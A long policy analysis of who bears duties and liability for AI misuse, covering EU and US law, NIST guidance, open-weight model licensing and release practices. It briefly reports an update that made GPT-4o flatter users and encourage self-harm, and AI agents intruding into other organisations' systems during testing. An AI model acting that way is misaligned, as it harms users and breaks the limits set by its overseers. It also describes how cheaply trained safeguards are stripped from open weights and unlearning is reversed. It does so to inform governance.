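The AI Act has no separate category for model-sharing sites. They might count as "distributors", but distributors have duties only for high-risk systems, and those duties have been postponed. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let people report illegal content. This helps when an uploader advertises a file for scams, but does little when a criminal downloads an ordinary model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose no duties specific to hosts.

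In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. The companies would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. An executive order of January 2021 called for the identity checks, and President Biden's October 2023 order on AI called for the reports.

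The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the reports on AI training but left the older order in place. A company selling computing power to strangers therefore had no new duty under the proposed rule.

The rule would have missed the bank fraud even if it had been finalized. The criminal used his own computers, he may not have been foreign, and retraining an existing model for scams is a much smaller job than the training runs the department wanted to know about. Customer checks are more useful against someone who has to rent a great deal of computing power.

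### Users

The EU's AI Act calls someone who uses an AI system in their work a "deployer". From the new dates in 2027 and 2028, deployers of high-risk systems must take measures to follow the provider's instructions, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires employers to inform workers before using such a system on them. These duties suit organisations that want to use their software properly, but they don't hinder someone who obtained it to defraud people.

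The ban on sexual images is the exception, because it prohibits a user's purpose. But the Act doesn't impose a deployer's obligations on people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities. On a plain reading, the ban covers the company that supplied the tool but may not cover a man who uses it at home to make a nude picture of his former girlfriend. His conduct would then be a matter for criminal law.

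Since August 2026, the Act has also required labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. The marks may help investigators with images and recordings, but a criminal with an open-weight model will presumably remove any he can. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that New York's law doesn't regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class.

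### The federal draft on misuse

NIST AI 800-1, the draft that the U.S. AI Safety Institute issued in January 2025, is the only one of these texts devoted to misuse. It gives organisations seven objectives:

1. Identify potential misuse risk.
2. Plan how to manage it.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary.
4. Measure the risk that a deployment would create.
5. Reduce that risk before deployment.
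6. Monitor misuse and respond to it.
7. Disclose how the organisation manages the risk.

Five of the seven objectives are mainly tasks for the period before release. The draft recommends practices for each objective, but lets organisations decide what is appropriate and proportionate to the risk. The guidelines are voluntary and concentrate on threats to public safety and national security, with weapons, cyberattacks and sexual images as the main examples. A company could follow them carefully without giving much thought to bank fraud.

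The draft also describes what eight other kinds of actor can do.

| Actor | Suggested role |
|---|---|
| Compute providers, such as cloud companies | Protect model weights and agree with developers on how much security is needed |
| Model-hosting platforms | Adopt terms of service that reduce misuse, monitor for it and report it |
| Adapters, application developers and deployers | Start from the developer's information and manage the risks of their own product |
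| App stores and other distribution platforms | Set terms, add safeguards and report misuse |
| Outside evaluators and auditors | Test models and help to set standards |
| Academics and other researchers | Develop better safeguards and ways to measure risk |
| Government agencies | Study classified risks, enforce the law and help society to withstand misuse |
| Users and the public | Report misuse and flaws in models |

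The cloud company's suggested role is to prevent the theft of a developer's model. The list includes no suggestion that the company find out what its own customers are doing.

### The argument over the initial developer

There is disagreement over whether guidance should focus on the initial developer. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives three reasons for this focus in its draft guidance: initial developers know the most about a model's design and basic capabilities, they can reduce risks early for every product built on the model, and they control how it is first released. The institute acknowledges that they may often share responsibility with downstream firms.

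Much of the case against focusing on developers comes from difficulties the draft itself describes. A developer cannot foresee every use of its model and may lack the expertise to judge whether the model would help with a biological weapon. Misuse also depends on the criminal's motives and resources and on society's defences. Controls on dangerous materials may matter more than anything a developer does. A developer could fairly ask why it should do most of the work when a laboratory supplier or a bank might prevent the same harm more reliably.

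More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on NIST's first draft guidance, released in July 2024. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* explains that the second draft emphasizes marginal risk more, adapts the guidance to open models and adds material for the rest of the supply chain, although developers "remain the main audience".

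The institute gives good reasons for making the developer responsible for testing before release, because nobody else can test as early or with as much knowledge. Those reasons are weaker for monitoring, where a host or an adapter may see more. The second draft only partly acknowledges this. It gives developers detailed practices under each objective, but gives the other parties a short paragraph each, mostly about what they "can" do.

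NIST's draft guidelines may never become final. Within a week of their publication, President Trump revoked the executive order they cite as part of their basis. The comment period ended on 15 March 2025, and a year later NIST's website still listed them as a draft.

### Bills in Congress

Three federal proposals would go further, but none had become law by early December 2026. All of them mainly concern developers.

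Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Obernolte said the bill focused on the largest developers and most advanced models, and required transparency, independent evaluation and reports of serious incidents. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, objected that the bill would override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Overriding state law would matter a great deal, because California and New York imposed the main binding duties on frontier developers in the United States.

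Trahan has since revised the bill. The news site Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that neither the new version nor its two rivals would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. But the revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which none of the laws in force requires for general-purpose models.

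The third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That wording fits a model that harms someone without being asked to better than one that writes a fraudulent letter at a user's request, so victims of misuse might gain little. Trahan's separate CLAIM Act could help them more. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and people who receive a scam letter are third parties.

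### Duties by actor

The table below shows the binding duties in the AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It leaves out voluntary guidance, bills and general law such as product liability. A dash means that these three laws impose no such duty. "High-risk" refers to the EU duties that start in December 2027 or August 2028. New York's duties, under the RAISE Act, start in January 2027. The column for checking who gets access has the fewest entries, although the criminal needed only a false name to download the model.

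| Actor | Test before release | Guard against misuse | Inform others in the chain | Check who gets access | Report incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of one of the most capable models | EU; California and New York, through a large developer's own framework | EU, for systemic risks; California and New York, through a large developer's own framework | EU; public reports in California and New York | — | EU, California, New York |
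| Developer of another general-purpose model | — | EU, for sexual images, if it supplies a complete system | EU, unless open-source | — | — |
| Adapter | High-risk only | EU, for sexual images; otherwise high-risk only | High-risk only | — | High-risk only |
| Model-sharing site | — | — | — | — | High-risk only, if it counts as a distributor |
| Cloud company | — | — | — | — | — |
| Professional user | — | EU, by not making banned sexual images; must follow instructions if high-risk | High-risk only | — | High-risk only |
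| Private user | — | — | — | — | — |

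## Do duties hold once model weights are public?

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer see who uses the model or stop them. Licences and use policies still formally apply, but they mostly restrain people who read them and could face consequences for breaking them. The duties most likely to prevent misuse are those a developer carries out before release, along with a few that model-sharing sites can carry out afterwards.

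### What a developer gives up

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for everyone at once. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o had made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released that August. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main model-sharing site. OpenAI could take down its own copy, but nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

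The developer also has no accounts to monitor or close, and anyone who runs the model can switch off the filters supplied with it. Criminals get this independence, but honest users often want it too. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that a government can run gpt-oss on classified computers cut off from the outside world, without a relationship with OpenAI or a usage policy to negotiate.

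Removing a model's trained safeguards takes some skill, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how a professional team can do it and release the result to people who couldn't have done it themselves. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already adapted thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. With one of these models, the criminal in the invented fraud might not have needed to retrain anything.

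### Licences and use policies

Three kinds of document can still restrict people who obtain the weights. A licence gives them legal permission to copy and change the model, sometimes on conditions. An acceptable use policy lists what they may not do with it. A model-sharing site's terms apply to anyone who uploads or downloads models there.

Most popular open-weight models come with few restrictions. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Only 21.2% referred to a use policy, while 61.4% had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which allow almost any use as long as the user credits the source. The 21.2% excludes Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up another 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for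 them, but neither their licences nor their model cards (the pages that describe each model) mention it. Including them would raise the share to about 40%, though someone who downloads a Qwen model may never learn that the policy exists.

Licensing is similar among less popular models. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Of those licensed models, 12.1% had a licence that restricts use and 61.5% had a standard open-source licence.

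A developer's use policy often doesn't bind anyone unless it is part of the licence. Chae and colleagues explain that an open-source licence is a one-sided grant of permission, so people can use the model without agreeing to anything. A use policy needs their agreement, and American courts have generally doubted that a link to terms on a website is enough. People can hardly agree to a policy that the model's page never mentions. The policy may also contradict the licence. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights with no conditions on use, so a developer that adds a list of forbidden uses is trying to take back rights it has already granted. The developer also usually can't find out what people do with the weights on their own computers.

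Another difficulty is that open-source licences rest on copyright, which requires a human author. No court has settled whether model weights qualify for copyright, and Chae and colleagues think they probably don't.

They recommend putting the use policy inside a licence written for AI models, as Meta does for its Llama models. This would give people notice of the policy and remove the contradiction, but it wouldn't help a developer discover violations. Llama's licence forbids military use, yet *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes allegations that people used Llama models for Chinese military purposes. McDuff and colleagues, who favour such licences, call the tools for tracking whether people obey them "severely lacking".

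A better licence would not have deterred the criminal in the hypothetical fraud, but it might have deterred a software company with customers and a legal department.

### How restrictions get lost

Companies and hobbyists who build on a model often drop its restrictions, perhaps without noticing. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for applications whose code ran any of 9,112 popular models. They compared licences across 362,424 links between a model and an application. In 35.5% of these links, the application's licence conflicted with the model's, nearly always because a permissive licence had replaced a more restrictive one. About 85% of the conflicts involved licences written for machine-learning models, which often limit use and require anyone who builds on the model to pass the limits on.

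The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the rules used to decide which licences conflict. Jewitt and colleagues wrote their own. On the same links, the European Commission's rules give 3.2%, and those from an earlier study give 1.1%. Jewitt and colleagues reply that the older rules ignore clauses specific to AI, which is plausible, since most of the conflicts they found involve those clauses. Still, a conflict is a licensing fault and doesn't mean that anyone misused a model. They calculated that application developers could have fixed 86.4% of the conflicts by choosing a different licence, so carelessness seems a likelier explanation than evasion.

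Restrictions also disappear when people adapt a model and others adapt the result. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected data on 2.14 million models on Hugging Face in October 2025. They identified 1,916 original models with visible restrictions on harmful use and traced their 133,812 descendants. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps of adaptation. At that rate, about a fifth would still show one after three steps.

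The researchers also asked how often the public record was good enough to judge whether a restriction applied. It was sufficient for 38% of models one step from the original, about half at some of the next few steps, and only 9% at the seventh. The record is often inadequate because restrictions stay visible only if each person who adapts the model writes them down again, whereas its abilities carry over automatically.

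The restrictions may still apply after seven steps. Xu and colleagues measured what people can see, and a legal obligation may continue even when the model's page no longer mentions it. But this is a weak defence of use policies, because a person who can't see a policy can hardly have agreed to it.

### Developers who could only discourage misuse

Developers may also dismiss restrictions as pointless without trying any. *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with eleven men who worked on or used an open-source program for making deepfakes, videos that replace one person's likeness with another's. The project shares code, not model weights, but its developers face a similar problem because its licence lets anyone use and change the program for any purpose.

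The project's leaders publicly opposed pornography made without consent. They had discussed a filter against pornographic content and a watermark to identify videos as fake, but decided against restrictions because anyone could remove them. They also feared users would move to an unrestricted copy of the project with no rules or moderators. Other participants thought that somebody else would build the technology anyway, or that blaming the project would be like blaming a paint manufacturer for an offensive picture.

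One participant was more hopeful. He thought built-in restrictions would stop many people who wanted a quick result and didn't care how the program worked, even if good programmers got around them. Stopping many people is a more sensible standard for a duty than stopping everyone, which hardly any precaution does. But the leaders' worry about copies is a serious objection, because people with no skill could also use a single unrestricted copy.

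In practice, the leaders refused technical help to anyone making pornography and banned people who asked for it. But one leader sometimes learned from crash reports that people were using the program for pornography, and he tried not to read those details because he needed the reports to improve the software.

Pressure from other companies had a more visible effect. Google had removed the project from its search results, and GitHub had put it behind a login page. The leaders responded with their public statements, removed pornographic images from old discussions, and adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub required before it would remove the login page. They complained that a rival project had apparently not been treated the same way, although its page linked directly to a pornographic website. Here a host got developers to do things that their licence had never required, but eleven interviews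 about one project can't show how often this happens.

### What hosts remove

GitHub could act because the project was well known. Hosts find it much harder to deal with an ordinary model that somebody might misuse later. Gorwa and Veale (2024) explain in *Moderating model marketplaces* that a model can contain objectionable material, as a picture or post can, but is also a tool that people can use in ways its uploader never considered.

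Their first example is GPT-4chan, a language model that the researcher Yannic Kilcher trained in 2022 on posts from a section of the forum 4chan known for far-right hate. He used it to post more than 30,000 messages there and uploaded it to Hugging Face, which had no content policy that covered the case. The company's chief executive first suggested leaving the model up if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let people try it with one click. The staff eventually blocked access completely, and one user objected that "a model is a tool". The case was comparatively easy because Kilcher had announced in a video what the model was and what he had done with it.

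Gorwa and Veale also studied GitHub and Civitai, a site for image generators where people had shared tools for making sexual images of people without their consent. The hosts had begun to restrict access to some models, check uploads automatically and use licences as a basis for moderation. They were largely making up these rules themselves, in what Gorwa and Veale call a "regulatory vacuum", which the EU's AI Act has done little to fill.

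Two years later, Casper and colleagues reported that sites such as Hugging Face could still struggle to identify and remove models that violate their policies. The sites carry too many models of too many kinds, and testing what each one could do after tampering would take a great deal of computing power. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

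A host can at least make licences clearer, though this would mainly help companies that want to obey the rules. Xu and colleagues simulated rules that Hugging Face might adopt for models with no clear licence. When the site copied a licence from an earlier model in the chain, the seven-step limit didn't change until the rule covered well over half of these models. Many of them had no earlier model with a clear licence to copy from. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence, with a restrictive one as the default, worked better. Enforcing this for half of the models raised the average limit to 8.5 steps, and enforcing it for three-quarters raised it to 19.8, though the results varied widely between runs.

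Tse and colleagues regard hosts and the firms that deploy models as the main parties still able to check customers and monitor use after release. Chae and colleagues suggest that hosting sites make people acknowledge a model's safety information before downloading the model, and remove models that investigators have repeatedly linked to misuse. Removal would make ready-made scam models harder to find, but it wouldn't have affected the criminal in the hypothetical fraud.

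### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If nobody can reliably control a model after release, the developer has to consider what goes into it beforehand. One option is to remove material on a dangerous subject from the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with material about biological threats. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, and they withstood thousands of steps of further training meant to teach it. Their performance on unrelated tasks didn't suffer.

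That is much better than most alternatives. Researchers have also tried "unlearning", which aims to remove knowledge a model has already acquired, but Bengio and colleagues report that others have reversed it by training the model on fewer than 100 examples.

In *Deep Ignorance*, however, filtering removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. A filtered model could also still answer questions about biological threats if someone gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer. This matters more as people connect models to search tools, though nobody seems to have tested how a filtered model compares with an unfiltered one when both can search.

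Other results are mixed. OpenAI researchers found filtering ineffective when they applied it to gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the method matter, but developers rarely publish enough about their filters for anyone to compare them. In the studies they review, filtering works better on whole fields of science or engineering than on narrow topics or general tendencies such as rudeness. Casper and O'Brien worked on both this review and the original study, so the review isn't an independent check. Tse and colleagues, who include neither of them, still ranked filtering among the most durable defences available in late 2026.

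Filtering the training data would not have helped prevent the bank fraud. A developer can leave out advanced virology and still have a good general-purpose model, but not if it also leaves out polite business letters. Hacking is somewhere in between, because people who defend computers need much of the same knowledge as people who attack them.

### Testing and staged release

A developer can also test a version of its model modified as a malicious user might modify it. Tests of the finished model with its safeguards intact give only a lower bound on what it might do. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers train a copy of the model for harmful purposes under controlled conditions, measure what it can then do, and give auditors full access to the weights. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before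 release.

These tests can mislead too, because a safeguard that withstands one kind of tampering may fail against another. The usual measure, how many training steps a safeguard survives, may also exaggerate the protection. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Testing is therefore most useful if a bad result can stop the release. In the United States, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the government's review seems to exclude open-weight models, partly because of a campaign led by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new trade association.

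Staged release gives a developer time to act on what it learns. In August 2026, Z.AI cited dual-use risks when it announced plans for its GLM-5.3 model. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from a framework that Z.AI helped to write, and it omits what the partners found and whether any result would have stopped the release.

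The framework itself would stop some releases. It sorts models into three zones by risk. Developers may publish the weights of low-risk models, should restrict or stage the release of riskier ones, and should suspend the release of the most dangerous. Özcan and colleagues put the burden of proof more firmly on the developer, which should publish weights only when it has credible evidence that it can manage the risks. Under that rule, a developer that skipped the tests would have no right to release the weights.

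### The case for releasing anyway

A developer that keeps its weights private also prevents a lot of good. Outsiders can use public weights to check a company's claims and study how a model works internally, which they often can't do through a website. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company. People can adapt the model to languages that large developers neglect, and security staff can use it to protect their own systems. Public weights also make everyone less dependent on a few firms. Tse and colleagues list most of these benefits, which are hard to dispute even though Z.AI has a commercial interest in them.

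*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that closing access doesn't by itself solve the security problem, because it moves the problem to places that are harder to see and govern. The paper treats model weights as more like encryption software than uranium centrifuges, because anyone can copy a file instantly. It therefore recommends putting more of the controls on computer hardware, but also supports some liability for commercial distributors for foreseeable harm. The comparison with encryption is convincing for weights that are already public, but less so for a model that only its developer has, since a file can't spread until someone releases it.

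The most important argument for release is that a model's marginal risk may be small, because people could already do much of the same harm without it. Suppose the criminal who stole $30 million could have stolen $24 million with an older open-weight model. Refusing to release the new model would then have saved the victims only $6 million. If he could have stolen the full $30 million anyway, refusing would have saved them nothing.

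This is the right comparison, but the result depends on the baseline, which should be what a criminal can get and use. A hosted chatbot with the same abilities is a poor baseline because its developer might have noticed the scam and closed the account. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that most evaluations still don't make such comparisons systematically.

Even a sound comparison with the previous release can mislead if developers repeat it for every release. If each of ten releases increases the expected harm by 5% over the one before, every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but the total rises by 63%. Developers should therefore sometimes compare a new model with what was available several years earlier, as well as with the latest release.

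The other reply is that a developer can release a model later but can't take it back. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's delay would cost honest users $40 million in lost benefits, and that there is a 5% chance the model will turn out to enable $2 billion of additional harm. The expected harm is $100 million, so waiting is worthwhile only if a year of hosted access has more than a 40% chance of revealing the problem. That chance might be low, because people who use a hosted model can't change it as freely as people who have the weights. A developer could raise it by letting testers retrain the model on the developer's servers.

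The calculation also assumes that nobody else releases a similar model during the year. If a rival does, honest users lose less from the delay, but the delay also prevents less harm. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese companies have kept publishing capable models despite repeated predictions that their government would stop them. A country that makes its developers wait therefore gains the most when their models are well ahead of anything people can already download.

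## Does a duty set in advance decide who is liable afterwards?

A duty set in advance only partly decides who is liable afterwards. A crime victim who proves a breach must still show that the breach caused a loss of a kind the law compensates, and then find a defendant who can pay. Lawmakers must separately decide whether a developer that met its duties is protected from claims, and they have done so in very different ways.

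### A claim for $5,000

Suppose a statute required the company in the hypothetical fraud to test whether its model would help with bank scams and to fix any problems it found. The company skipped the test, and a retired teacher who lost $5,000 in the fraud sues it for negligence in an American court.

The teacher must first show that the company owed a duty of care to people like her. Courts can be reluctant to recognise such a duty when a criminal did the harm. In Hamilton v. Beretta (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no such duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, partly because the makers were so remote from the crimes and the possible claimants were so numerous. The statute helps her establish a duty if its purpose is to protect the public from fraud, but a duty to file documents with a regulator would help her less.

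The statute helps the teacher most with proving breach, because she only has to show that there was no test. She may still need the company's records for that, since *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that developers' testing and safety practices are often highly opaque. Without the statute, she would have to prove what a reasonably careful developer would have done, and norms about reasonable AI safety practices are still emerging, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault without looking inside an AI system, such as when a self-driving car runs a red light. That won't work for the teacher, because the model did nothing visibly wrong.

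Causation is harder to prove, because the claimant has to show that obeying the statute would probably have prevented her loss, meaning a chance above 50%. In the earlier numerical example, safeguards cut the yearly chance of misuse from 0.6% to 0.3% when the host also screened its users. If misuse follows a release without safeguards, there is therefore a 50% chance that they would have stopped it, and the claimant narrowly loses. Because the rule is all or nothing, a developer that skipped a safeguard with a 40% chance of stopping the crime owes nothing, while one that skipped a safeguard with a 60% chance can owe full damages. The penalties that made both companies behave well in the example would therefore have to come from a statute.

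The company can also argue that the criminal's free choice caused the loss. American courts generally ask whether the harm was among the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. A hotel clerk who gives a stranger the key to a guest's room can't avoid liability by arguing that the thief acted freely, because the risk of theft is what made handing over the key careless. A statute that requires a test for bank scams helps the teacher in the same way, because it identifies fraud as the risk, while one that requires a test for biological weapons doesn't help her case.

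Even with a duty to test in place, her claim could also fail because she lost only money. American courts often refuse to compensate a purely financial loss in a negligence claim between strangers.

Even if she wins, the company may be unable to pay, and in many states the jury can assign part of the fault to the criminal. If the jury assigns him 90% of the fault and the state makes each wrongdoer pay only its own share, the company owes her $500. Contracts can also shift the cost to someone else. The advocacy group Future of Life Institute (2026), arguing for a model bill on strict liability, complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms, which have little ability to test or fix the underlying model.

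### What a legislature can attach to a duty

A legislature that creates a duty can also decide how it affects a victim's claim. The table compares four possibilities for a developer whose model a criminal has misused. In all four, the victim must still prove causation and a loss that the law compensates.

| Link | If the developer broke its duty | If the developer kept its duty |
|---|---|---|
| Breach proves fault | The victim need not prove carelessness separately | The victim can still try to prove carelessness in some other way |
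| Compliance is a safe harbour | The victim has an ordinary negligence claim | The victim has no claim |
| Strict liability | The developer pays | The developer pays |
| No link | The victim has an ordinary negligence claim, and the state may fine the developer | The victim has an ordinary negligence claim |

In many American states, breaking a safety statute counts as negligence, or as evidence of it, if the victim belongs to the group the statute protects and suffers the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. A breach matters even more under federal gun law, which since 2005 has barred most suits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their products. One of the few exceptions applies when the defendant knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns and the violation caused the harm. This exception is hard to use. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously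 rejected Mexico's suit against American gun makers because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they aided dealers' illegal sales.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives AI developers a kind of safe harbour. The act bans, among other things, developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to encourage crime or self-harm. A developer isn't liable under the act if someone else used its system in a banned way. A developer also has a defence if it found a violation through its own testing or review while substantially following NIST's risk framework. But only the attorney general can enforce the act, so these defences protect developers from fines, not from victims' ordinary claims.

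Bills in other states would also have protected developers from victims' claims. As introduced in 2026, Illinois's SB 3444 would have shielded developers of the most expensive models from liability for "critical harms" if they had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The bill could therefore have barred claims by victims of a biological attack without affecting any claim the teacher had. An early version of California's SB 813 (2025) would have given developers certified by a state-approved private body a defence against injury claims.

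A safe harbour gives companies certainty and can get them to reveal information they would otherwise keep private. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) considers ordinary liability, no-fault compensation, and immunity in return for audits and disclosure, and suggests investigating how to combine them. An independent audit seems a much better condition for immunity than a published plan, because the developer writes the plan. But a company with full immunity has little financial reason to deal with a danger that the auditors missed. It would be safer to treat compliance as evidence of care, which a victim could rebut.

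The Future of Life Institute's model bill would apply strict liability to the most powerful AI systems if they cause catastrophic harm, by analogy with ultrahazardous activities in American law. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, also thinks this doctrine fits, because advanced AI creates some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues for liability over a list of required safeguards. It would hold developers liable even when nobody can prove a particular dangerous ability was foreseeable, because developers understand the risks best.

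California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't mention victims' claims or give victims a right to sue over a breach. A court might still treat a breach as evidence of negligence under the general rule. That could help someone hurt in a catastrophe, but the teacher's loss isn't the kind of harm these laws address. In September 2026, US senators were considering a similar federal proposal, which would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The senators called this a "duty of care", but a duty to satisfy the commerce secretary may do little for victims unless Congress also lets them rely on it.

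### Product liability in Europe

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, victims can use the breach of a duty set in advance to support a claim, but they do not have to show one. The EU's product liability rules date from 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The revision, adopted in 2024, makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

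A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove carelessness. The court presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the maker fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to produce. The maker can try to rebut either presumption.

Under the directive, if a defect and the act of a third party, such as a criminal, together caused the damage, the third party's part doesn't reduce what the maker owes the victim. But the product must be defective, and a model that writes good letters on request may not be.

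Even if the AI system were defective, the teacher would get nothing. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. The directive also covers damage to property and to personal data. A victim might have a claim if the scam had made them medically ill, but 6,000 people who lost only their savings would not. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it might not cover some open-weight models.

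In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault under national law, which in some countries can cover lost money. If a developer had broken a duty intended to prevent the damage, a court could in certain cases have presumed that the breach affected what the AI system produced. This would have helped the teacher with the weakest part of her claim, which is linking the developer's breach to the model's output. She would still have had to connect that output to her loss, but she could use the letter to do so. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

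Several members of the European Parliament now want new liability rules. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed one of them, Brando Benifei, about the gaps left by the withdrawal. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that centrist parties are divided and quotes a Green member's reply to worries about innovation: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". Recent cases in which AI agents got into other organisations' systems during testing have driven much of this debate. A law written with those cases in mind might do little for people defrauded by a human criminal.

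### The American argument over lawsuits and rules

The White House would rather rely on liability than write new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October his new AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but didn't specify the consequences for companies that don't.

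This approach lets courts deal with harms that no legislator thought of, but it gives up what would help victims most, a duty that makes a breach easy to prove. Eastland also quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, who says it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) likewise finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

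Some senators want to fill these gaps with legislation. At a subcommittee hearing on 30 September, the Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, argued that people who make a product recklessly should be responsible for the damage: "If you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). His plan would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have introduced the bill. Most other Republicans at the hearing were more worried about falling behind China.

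Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that the senators want civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models, but their plan may not cover some misuse. Recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, which is harder to prove than negligence. A company that never thought to test for bank scams was careless but probably not reckless. The plan also concentrates on hacking, so a criminal who used a model only to write persuasive letters might fall outside it.

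Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the hearing, warned of a further difficulty in criminal law, which is that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written with human beings in mind. He also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* explains that a company can usually commit a crime that requires intent only through a person with a guilty mind. In the United States that person can be any employee acting within the scope of the job and for the company's benefit, while under English law it is a senior manager. If an AI agent hacks a bank by itself, there may be no one with a guilty mind. In the invented fraud, the guilty mind is the criminal's. Managers would be criminally liable if they knowingly sold him a scam tool, but not if they were merely careless.

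### Weil's proposals

The law professor Gabriel Weil would give liability the central role in governing AI. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes to hold AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. He has argued for reforms with both aims since 2024. Some of these reforms apply only to autonomous agents, while others also make sense for human misuse.

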